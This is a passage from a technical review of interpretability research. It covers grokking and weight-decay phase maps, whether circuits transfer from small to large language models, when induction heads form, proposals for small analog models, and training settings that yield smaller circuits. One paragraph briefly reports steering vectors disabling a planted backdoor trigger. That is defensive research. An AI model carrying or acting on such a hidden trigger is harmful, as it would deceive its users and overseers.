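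The product of learning rate, weight decay and steps to generalize also differed, typically 0.92 in Pracher and colleagues' transformers but about 8 to 13 in Xu's. The optimizers (the rules for updating the weights) may explain part of this gap. Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent, while Xu and Verma used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The same weight decay setting can therefore be much stronger in one paper than in another.

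### A threshold for Fourier structure

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, looked at what weight decay does to individual neurons. They trained a two-layer network with 2,000 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113, with 10% of the training labels replaced by random ones. They compared four weight decays, using the optimizer Adam:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Held-out pairs |
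|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorized | Not learned |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorized | Learned |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Learned |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

With AdamW, they needed about a thousand times as much weight decay for similar results.

Their explanation concerns how waves grow within a neuron. Each neuron has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the output. For small weights, a wave of a given frequency in one set grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two. If all three have the same strength x and their phases match, then

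dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a constant. The wave grows only if x is above λ/C at the start. Above this value it grows faster and faster, and below it the wave dies out. Doubling the weight decay doubles the starting strength a wave needs, so fewer neurons survive. The first frequency to take off dominates its neuron.

This is an upper limit on weight decay, whereas Verma's threshold is a lower one. It explains how too much weight decay can eliminate every useful neuron, but not why the network without weight decay fails to generalize. The equations also stop applying once the weights are large. In a small test with modulus 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons in the real network developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations gave the same frequency for 93% of those.

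Wang and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's weights a single frequency accounts for, whether the frequencies matched across the three sets of weights, and whether the phases lined up. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and a single frequency dominated each of the few that grew. Frequency matching and phase alignment emerged together during training.

### Which general solution?

The Clock and the Pizza both reach full accuracy, so maps based on accuracy can't show whether a network in the grokking region uses the Clock, the Pizza, or a non-circular method.

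The time a network takes to generalize doesn't show which algorithm it learned either. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models, which don't learn new features, can also follow the 1/(ηλ) law. They observed Fourier structure forming in a separate network trained on addition modulo 97, but did not use it to label the runs in their grid. Verma tracked how similar the attention heads were and how widely they spread their attention, but left the question of what the heads compute to later work.

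Xu's geometric measurements suggest that the solutions may vary within the region. Xu rebuilt a working two-task network from the main directions in which its weights had moved during training. This took five directions at a weight decay of 0.5 but about eight at 0.1. The network trained at 0.1 might have learned a different algorithm, or reached the same one by a less direct path.

The random labels in Wang and colleagues' experiment provide a simple additional way to distinguish between networks that generalize. The networks with weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.0005 would both count as having generalized, but only the first still memorizes the random labels. A map based only on held-out accuracy would put them in the same region, even though the first contains both kinds of solution and the second contains mainly the general one.

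Examining a network's mechanism can also show that it was labelled too early. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, followed 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% and the share of variation in hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. At intervals, the researchers also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. An accuracy map made between those two points would have labelled the networks as memorizing, although their features already supported the general answer. The networks used an unusual update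 rule with steps of fixed length, so the gap may be different in ordinary training.

Longer training can lead to the opposite error. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs at weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, and four of them generalized but no longer did so by the end.

These readouts help distinguish memorization from a general solution, but they don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both use waves with matching frequencies. Telling those two apart would require computing measures such as gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance for every network in a weight-decay sweep. Such a sweep would also help settle the dispute over attention and modular addition, where the networks compared differed in both weight decay and attention.

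## Testing whether a map predicts the mechanisms of larger models

Most maps so far come from networks with only a few layers, because a sweep takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which would be too expensive with a large language model. A map would therefore be most useful if researchers could make it with small networks and apply it to large ones.

The claim that a map transfers can mean four things, and each needs its own test:

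| Claim | Prediction to write down first | Test on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The same algorithms exist | A list of algorithms, with a readout and cutoff for each | Compute the readouts, intervene on each step, and count the networks that match nothing on the list |
| The boundary moves by a known rule | The boundary's position at the new size, with a margin of error | Train several seeds on each side of that position |
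| Mechanisms appear in the same order | The order, and roughly when each appears | Apply the readouts to copies saved throughout training |
| A setting has the same effect | The algorithm that becomes more common when the setting changes | Train networks that differ only in that setting |

A map can correctly predict some features of a larger model and not others. When Park and colleagues quadrupled the width of their Markov chain network, the algorithm and the effect of more chains stayed the same, but the boundary moved from about 64 chains to about 1,024. This sixteenfold increase would fit a rule that the number of chains at the boundary grows with the square of the width, which predicts about 16,000 chains for a network sixteen times as wide as the original. Some power law fits any two points, so testing the rule requires a network of a third width.

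Researchers need to commit to a prediction before they examine the larger model. Otherwise they can choose attention heads, cutoffs or a level of description that happen to agree with the map. They also need a simple rival prediction, such as a boundary that doesn't move, to show that the map improves on it.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provided the main early evidence that algorithms persist as models grow. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training.

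Their most detailed analysis is of indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. A further group of heads lowers the logit of "John".

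From this description, Tigges and colleagues derived scores for how much each step contributes, compared with everything else that could feed into the same point. The scores were generally above 50% in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. Individual heads were less stable. One name-mover head in the 160-million-parameter model took on its role after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly lost it at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the scores did not change dramatically.

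This comes close to a proper test of persistence, because the measures came from the smallest Pythia model that learned the task and also worked in a model 17 times its size. Other mechanisms could still contribute, since a step that scores 50% accounts for only half of the effect. The models also share an architecture and training data, and the comparison could only include tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may well show different trends.

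Later studies of different model families also find that functions are more stable than the parts that perform them. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models of computer code. Both had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but the circuits involved different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to tell whether architecture, data or starting weights caused the difference. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits also differ between language models of about a billion parameters with different architectures. If the largest models differ as much, each will need its own analysis.

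### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to use a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one. They gave every attention head and feed-forward layer in the small model an importance score for a task. A learned matrix then converted these scores into scores for the larger model's components. To test the predicted scores, they kept the larger model's highest-scoring components and replaced the activity of the rest with activity from an altered input. They repeated this with many different numbers of components kept and averaged how much of the model's performance remained.

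In the strictest version, they trained the matrix on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. The circuits it predicted for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 on average. Circuits extracted directly from the larger model scored 0.38, and those predicted by an untrained random matrix scored 0.25.

The results were weaker for larger jumps in model size. On a multiple-choice task, the best prediction from the 1-billion to the 8-billion model scored 0.51, against 1.02 for direct extraction and 0.25 for the random matrix. The prediction therefore closed about a third of the gap between the random matrix and direct extraction. Shao and colleagues report 50% recovery, which measures from zero instead. For the three pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the calculation from the random baseline gives 6% to 14%. The success with the 3-billion Llama model may also be partly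 due to a weak comparison, because direct extraction scored only 0.47 on the multiple-choice task for that model.

Training the matrix requires many interventions on the larger model, so this is not a forecast. In a control that comes closer to one, Shao and colleagues matched components by relative depth alone, which needs no training on the larger model. The resulting circuits did no better than random on any task, so a component's relative depth in a small model is little help in deciding where to look in a larger one.

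### Attention type or model family?

The design of the attention layers might matter more than size, as *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues from a comparison of two model families with different kinds of attention.

An attention head works with three lists of numbers at each position. A query represents what the position is looking for, a key represents what it offers to others, and a value is the information it passes on. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries Q, keys K and values V. The output of head i is

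softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

where d is the length of each query and key. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model is running. If r query heads share each set, head i computes

softmax(QᵢKⱼᵀ / √d) Vⱼ, where j is i/r rounded down.

For example, each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads, so r = 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 share the second.

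Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, copying by induction heads, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, always choosing the most damaging, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage:

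| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh summarizes this as one or two heads for grouped-query attention and tens to hundreds for standard attention. The table supports a difference but not those ranges. Two of the Qwen models needed six removals for induction, and the Pythia models needed only two to five for indirect objects. When each model was tested on all the facts it could recall, Pythia-6.9B needed only four. The induction figure for Pythia-160M means little, because that model had no measurable induction circuit. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper reports one removal in the table but eight in the text.

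The counts are hard to compare across families. As Venkatesh points out, removing a key-value head disrupts all the query heads that share it, six or seven in these models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one disables half of a layer's attention. Removing Pythia heads in groups of six would make the comparison fairer.

In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the head whose removal did the most damage was also in the first layer, both for indirect objects and for facts. Removing a head there might corrupt the input to every later layer, in which case the head would be needed for many tasks, not a compact circuit for either of these two. Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer as a control, which did no harm but doesn't rule this out. Removing the first-layer head during several unrelated tasks would be a better check.

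Attention type is also confounded with model family. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer, and Venkatesh used different prompts for each on the factual questions. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without key-value sharing. Small models would be enough for a first test that varies r along with other settings.

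The Qwen results show that a small model can be a poor guide to larger ones in its own family. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the most important head was in the last layer for the indirect-object task and in layer 4 for the factual task, while in both larger models it was in layer 0 for both tasks. Venkatesh calls this change a phase transition, but with three models and no repeated seeds, it could equally be a peculiarity of the smallest model.

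### How circuit size changes with scale

The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for their copying task show how circuit size changes across five Pythia models. Their method treats every connection between two components as an edge and discards the edges that matter least:

| Model | Edges in the whole model | Share kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 |
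| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 |

These figures are averages over input words, from the rarest to the most common. Depending on word frequency, the share was 29% to 32% in the smallest model and 2.5% to 3.2% in the largest.

From the smallest model to the largest, the share of edges in the circuit falls to an eleventh of its initial value, while the number of edges rises more than fivefold. Larger models therefore have circuits that are sparser but take more work to understand. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models' circuits have more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, depending on the task.

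The number of parameters doesn't determine these figures, however. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so it has far fewer possible edges and a smaller circuit. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models have the same layout of layers and heads and differ mainly in width, and the wider one has the smaller circuit. This doesn't establish that width makes circuits more compact, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and the wider model's circuit reproduces its model's predictions less closely. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changes circuit size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between these two models. Finding a rule for how circuits grow with model size would require circuits that reproduce their models' predictions equally well.

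### Is it a circuit for the task at all?

Finding similar circuits for the same task in a small and a large model is good evidence of a shared mechanism only if circuits for different tasks are less similar. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this within individual models, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and combined the parts that occurred in at least half of them. They then measured consistency, which is how much of a single example's circuit belongs to the combined one, and specificity, which is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. With their main extraction method, the results depended on whether the parts were whole components or single neurons:

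| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable, but removing the circuit for addition harms an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but change from one example to the next. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani also tested features found by sparse autoencoders, which behaved much like neurons.

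A comparison between model sizes therefore needs another task as a control. If the small model's addition circuit predicts the large model's indirect-object circuit as well as the small model's indirect-object circuit does, the match reflects general-purpose components. As a control, Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's importance scores, which usually made the predictions worse, but they did not test scores from another task. Their good results on unseen tasks might partly reflect components that every task needs.

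Researchers also need to know how much circuits vary within one model before they attribute a difference between models to size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as different wordings. On average, the circuits for two variants shared 30% to 66% of their combined most important edges, depending on the task and model. In one Qwen model, the circuit for one variant of a task recovered 39% of the performance on another variant, whose own circuit recovered 93%. A small and a large model could easily seem to use different mechanisms just because they were tested with slightly different prompts. The extraction method can also change the circuit. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that were less alike than the circuits their main method produced for two different tasks.

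### The order and timing of mechanisms

The timing of simple mechanisms seems to carry over between model sizes better than their location. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads formed soon after about 2 billion training tokens in most Pythia models, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Each kind of head appeared before or together with the ability it supports. Trott compared how previous-token heads developed in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, these heads formed slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks.

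Larger models don't learn everything earlier, though. The Pythia models that learned indirect object identification fastest had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it about as fast as the 160-million one.

Distinct training stages in a small network may also disappear in a larger one. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a network with a single attention head learned an in-context task in distinct stages, with a different circuit at each. With two heads, each head specialized in a different circuit, and accuracy rose more smoothly. A single head has to take on different roles one after another, so a map made with single-head networks could show boundaries between training stages that don't exist in networks with more heads.

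### The nearest thing to a boundary forecast

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a formula for when induction heads form. Here B is the number of sequences in a training batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

updates before induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For the Pythia models, which use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 390 of the 143,000 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23%, but each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the model trains on 55% more tokens before the heads form.

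The formula has no term for model size. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding one did not significantly improve the fit. Given the uncertainty, a tenfold larger model could still form its induction heads anywhere from about a quarter sooner to a third later, so this result doesn't contradict the small effect of size that Trott found for previous-token heads.

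The reported correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens is 0.986, partly because both numbers include the batch size multiplied by the sequence length. More convincingly, the formula usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation in groups of models left out of the fit. But those groups were not chosen by size, so this doesn't test whether a formula fitted to small models predicts large ones. Also, all the models above 350 million parameters came from the Pythia family and had the same batch size and sequence length. A stricter test would fit the formula only to the smaller models, then predict the number of tokens for models with more than a billion parameters at several batch sizes.

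The same researchers also mapped a boundary between training data that produces induction heads and data that doesn't. One axis is frequency, which is how often a token that appeared earlier in the sequence comes up again. The other is reliability, which is how often the same token follows it the second time. They trained 60 small models on sequences with controlled values of both and fitted the boundary

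reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. All 60 models had two layers and 50 million parameters. The formula makes a precise prediction for larger models, and testing it would only require training a few of them on each side of the line. The formula might also apply to natural training data, because researchers can measure frequency and reliability in ordinary text.

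None of these studies located, in small models, a boundary between algorithms, predicted where it would fall in a larger model, and then checked the prediction. Tigges and colleagues tested whether an algorithm persists, Shao and colleagues trained their mapping on the larger model, and Aoyama and colleagues included the large models in their fit.

An explanation of the boundary might make such a forecast possible without a full sweep at the larger size. If the boundary depends on which of two circuits forms first, researchers could measure how long each takes to form in a larger network and calculate where the times are equal. Nguyen and Reddy did something similar at a single size, using timing measurements from separate networks to correctly predict how the boundary moves with context length. The formula for induction heads suggests that their formation time hardly depends on model size.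 If larger models memorize faster, as Park and colleagues concluded for wider networks, the boundary should move towards more diverse data as models grow. That agrees with the Markov chain results, but nobody has yet shown it for language models.

Copying a setting's value from a small network to a large one is riskier than predicting the direction of its effect. In Verma's experiments, a weight decay of 1.0 made the smallest transformers generalize but caused those with 85 million parameters to collapse. Effects can also fade with size, as Raventós and colleagues found for the effect of width on the data-diversity threshold. A test of whether a setting has the same effect at both sizes should therefore cover a range of values at each.

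### Should labs release small models as guides?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring AI labs to release a small "analog" of every frontier model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and a similar architecture. Labs would train it on the same data with the same objectives, train it further on the large model's outputs, and publish its weights within one to three months of the large model's release. Outside researchers could then study the analog while the labs kept their largest models private.

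The proposal relies on evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Most of this evidence concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, a vector made for a model with half a billion parameters disabled a planted back door, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. After a small trained network converted the vector for a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, it reduced the trigger's success rate there from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, researchers transferred vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

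These results show that the models represent some of the same information in ways that a fitted conversion can match, but not that they process it by the same algorithm. The larger models were also at most about eight times the size of the smaller ones, while the proposal would need findings to carry over to models 20 to 200 times as large. Training the analog further on the large model's outputs brings its behaviour closer to the large model's, but networks with identical behaviour can still use different algorithms.

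The estimated cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog, about $93,000, also seems too low for a model trained on the same data. It covers 5,700 GPU-hours of training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, that is enough for about 170 billion tokens. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and current frontier models are trained on many trillions. A cheaper analog trained on less data would be a less reliable guide, because the amount and variety of data can change which algorithm a network learns.

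Even a faithful analog would be only one point on a map, so studying it alone won't reveal a boundary between its size and the larger model's. Releasing three or four sizes with identical training would let researchers see whether a mechanism is changing with size and extrapolate the trend. Much of this research uses Pythia because it already provides such a series, but its models are small by current standards. Trott's comparison of seeds stops at 410 million parameters, and with only one run at each larger size, researchers can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

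Web text is harder to map than the Markov chain data because it mixes many tasks that differ in difficulty and frequency. One model could memorize common facts and infer rare patterns from context, which would put it on opposite sides of the same boundary for different inputs. Larger models can also run several mechanisms at once. A phase diagram that assigns one algorithm to each model would capture neither possibility, so a useful forecast would have to give the share of each mechanism for a particular kind of input.

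### Which properties should carry over

Trott's theory of generalizability helps in deciding what to predict by distinguishing five kinds of correspondence between circuits. Function has the best support so far, at least for simple tasks within one model family. Timing carries over approximately. Relationships between components should carry over when the function depends on them, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head. Position is a poor candidate because it varies between seeds, and Shao and colleagues' test found that matching components by relative depth failed. Trott did not test whether similar circuits occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights.

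Trott also suggests looking for mechanisms that operate directly on tokens and clearly help the model predict the next one. Induction heads meet both conditions, which may be why they turn up in models of so many sizes. These criteria help predict that a larger model will have some mechanism for a useful job. They help less when several algorithms do the job equally well, as the Clock and the Pizza do. Predicting which one a larger network will use also requires a theory of the boundary between them.

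## Choosing training settings for more inspectable solutions

Researchers can look for training settings that lead to solutions people can find, describe and check with modest effort, instead of trying to predict which solution a large network will learn. Before they sweep a setting for this purpose, they need a numerical measure of how inspectable a solution is.

### Measures that can disagree

The usual measure of inspectability is the size of the smallest circuit that preserves a network's behaviour, counted in neurons, connections or other parts. Comparisons are fair only between networks with equal loss, since a worse network may have a smaller circuit just because it does less. The circuits must also reproduce their networks' behaviour equally well.

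Another measure is whether the circuit is stable across inputs, seeds and extraction runs. If it changes, an explanation of one circuit is of little use for understanding the next.

Researchers can also test how well a description predicts the network's behavior. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most. The language model then used only this description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

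Pruning can make a network's weights split more cleanly into separate groups without reducing the number of nodes in its circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. The score for how cleanly the weights split rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% and to 1.03 at 90%, where 0 means no more cleanly than shuffled weights. Before pruning, the circuit for one image class contained an average of 15% of the network's roughly 74,000 nodes. After pruning, that share was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher. The pruned circuits were roughly three to nine times smaller when counted in weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

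### The same algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

Training settings can also change the size of a circuit without changing the algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Grokking Can Be Steered* with networks that add modulo 31. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 60% of the possible input pairs. The researchers varied the learning rule, meaning both how training computes a signal for each weight and how the optimizer turns that signal into an update.

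They call the learning signal that a neuron receives its credit. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron j's incoming weights, |gⱼ| its length and ḡ the average length in the layer. Credit equalization replaces gⱼ with

g̃ⱼ = (gⱼ / |gⱼ|) × ((1 − β)|gⱼ| + βḡ)

The direction stays the same and only the length changes. If two neurons have credits of 1 and 3, the average is 2. Setting β to 0 leaves training unchanged, setting it to 0.5 gives the neurons credits of 1.5 and 2.5, and setting it to 1 gives them 2 each.

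To measure how widely the computation is spread, Sager and colleagues took the length aⱼ of each neuron's list of outgoing weights and computed the participation ratio

PR = (Σaⱼ)² / (n Σaⱼ²)

where n is the number of neurons. Four neurons with lengths 6, 3, 1 and 0 have a ratio of 10² / (4 × 46) = 0.54. Multiplying by 4 gives an effective count of 2.2 neurons. Four equal lengths would give a ratio of 1 and an effective count of 4.

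With the Adam optimizer and ordinary credit, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Full equalization raised the effective number to 254. Test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976, while training loss changed by at most a few percent. Outgoing weights alone could be misleading, because a ReLU neuron has the same effect on the next layer if its outgoing weights shrink and its incoming weights grow to match. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer's logit. Participation computed from these effects rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

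The cause is how Adam combines the gradient with weight decay. Adam divides each update by the recent size of its input, which in this setup is the gradient plus the decay term. A neuron with a tiny gradient still gets full-sized updates, but they consist mostly of decay, so its weights shrink. Weakening the decay of low-credit neurons instead of changing the gradients also raised participation to 0.99, while scaling gradient and decay together left it at 0.57.

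They also compared optimizers, which rescale updates at different levels:

| Learning rule | What it rescales separately | Test accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Each weight | 0.998 | 0.595 |
| RMSProp | Each weight | 0.992 | 0.470 |
| Lion | Each weight | 0.985 | 0.535 |
| Adafactor | Each weight, approximately | 0.991 | 0.518 |
| LAMB | Each weight and each layer | 0.995 | 0.543 |
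| LARS | Each layer | 0.967 | 0.613 |
| Muon | Each weight matrix | 0.999 | 0.524 |
| Shampoo | Each weight matrix | 0.986 | 0.555 |
| Nero | Each neuron | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Adam with full equalization | Each neuron, then each weight | 0.976 | 0.992 |

Nero is the only unmodified optimizer in the table that spreads the computation widely, and the only one that rescales each neuron separately. But it also ran without weight decay, so either difference could explain its result. Adam-mini also uses one scale per neuron, but it kept the weight decay and stayed at 0.586. The balance between credit and decay therefore explains the results better than the level at which the optimizer rescales.

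All these networks seem to use the same algorithm, based on waves in a + b − c. In both the ordinary and the equalized network, waves fitted to the logits classified every held-out pair correctly. Adding the Pizza's terms to the fit explained at most 0.12% more of the variance. The networks also scored above 0.97 on distance irrelevance, although networks with joined inputs tend to score high anyway.

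The match is closest at a coarse level of description. The waves explain only 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's logits and 42% in the equalized network's. The equalized network also relies on more frequencies. When the researchers kept only the eight strongest frequencies, the equalized network scored 86% and the ordinary network 97%.

Each kind of circuit has practical advantages:

| Test | Concentrated (β = 0) | Distributed (β = 1) |
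|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

Learning subtraction from scratch took 1,410 epochs. Of the two networks that already knew addition, only the concentrated one learned subtraction faster than that. Its nearly unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of its lead over the distributed network. Learning multiplication from scratch took 1,200 epochs, less than either network needed, so knowing addition slowed both.

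For inspection, the concentrated circuit seems the better choice because it has fewer neurons to examine. However, participation is a poor guide to how many neurons a circuit needs. Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did least harm on the training pairs, and counted how many remained just before test accuracy fell below 95%:

| Training | Starting accuracy | Effective neurons | Neurons needed |
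|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.998 | 152 | 70 |
| Adam with full equalization | 0.980 | 254 | 155 |
| AdamW | 0.992 | 238 | 77 |
| Adam with a decaying gain for each neuron | 0.975 | 25 | 24 |

AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, spreads the outgoing weights almost evenly, but its circuit is nearly as small as Adam's. The smallest circuits came from giving each neuron a gain, a trainable number that multiplies the neuron's input, and letting weight decay shrink it. At a width of 2,048, these circuits had 18 neurons, compared with 73 for ordinary Adam and 171 with equalization.

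The equalized network may still be easier to describe neuron by neuron. On average, a single frequency accounted for 88% of the strength of a neuron's input weights in the equalized network and 67% in the ordinary one, though the nearly unused neurons might have lowered the ordinary network's average.

### When features share neurons

Many neurons in language models are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a word is a name.

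*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mapped when superposition occurs. In its simplest experiment, a model had to compress two features into one hidden number and then reconstruct both. It could ignore one feature or store both by giving them opposite signs. In the second case, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the feature strengths, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is active, but the features partly cancel when both are.

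A short calculation shows where the boundary lies. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and has a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Without bias terms, the average squared errors are

ignoring the second feature: Ip/3

storing both: (1 + I)p²/6

Storing both features is better when p is below 2I/(1 + I). For I = 0.5, this limit is 0.67. At p = 0.1, ignoring the second feature gives a loss of 0.017, while storing both gives a loss of only 0.0025 because the two are rarely active together. At p = 0.9, the losses are 0.15 and 0.20, so ignoring the second feature is better. If I is above 1, the alternative to storing both is to ignore the first feature, and the limit becomes 2/(1 + I).

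Elhage and colleagues compared a calculation of this kind with trained models. For each point on the map, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The models either did not learn the extra feature, stored it in superposition or dedicated the hidden dimension to it, and the transitions between these outcomes looked sharp. Most properties of text are rare, so a language model should be well inside the superposition region. Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025).

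They also found that weight decay controls superposition in a similar toy model with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. With strong weight decay, the model represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions. With little or none, it represents far more. The strongest superposition came from a modified rule that pulls the length of each feature's weights towards 1.

At the same width, models with less superposition had higher loss because they did not represent the features they had no room for. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i, the 39 most common of 1,000 features account for 57% of all occurrences. A model with 39 dimensions and no superposition would miss the other 43%.

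Weight decay may also change how features overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that, in a toy model trained on word lists from internet text, features that tend to occur together can share directions in a way that helps reconstruct them. This arrangement was more common with weight decay, so increasing weight decay doesn't reliably give each feature its own neuron.

### Earlier attempts to train readable networks

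Two earlier methods tried to make networks more readable by changing their training. SoLU (softmax linear unit), a 2022 activation function, increased the share of neurons responding to a single recognizable concept, with no loss of language-modelling performance. But its inventors acknowledged that lower activity can hide a neuron's other roles without removing them. Brain-inspired modular training, from 2023, places neurons in space and penalizes long connections so that visible modules form. Later work on related methods gave mixed results. According to Zhang's survey of that work, image classifiers trained to form clusters had smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes.

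Korznikov and colleagues strictly limited neuron activity, rather than gently discouraging it as SoLU does. In each feed-forward layer of a small language model for children's stories, only the K most active neurons keep their output. They trained 35 models, combining seven widths with five settings of K, including no limit. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active per token. It scored 0.866 on the description test, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without the limit and 0.605 for a narrower one with the same loss.

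With the limit, a model must be wider to reach the same loss. The narrower model reached that loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 15 further prompts in the main model. Fourteen preserved at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12. All 35 models share one seed, so the results don't show how stable the neurons or circuits are across seeds.

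### Holding most weights at zero

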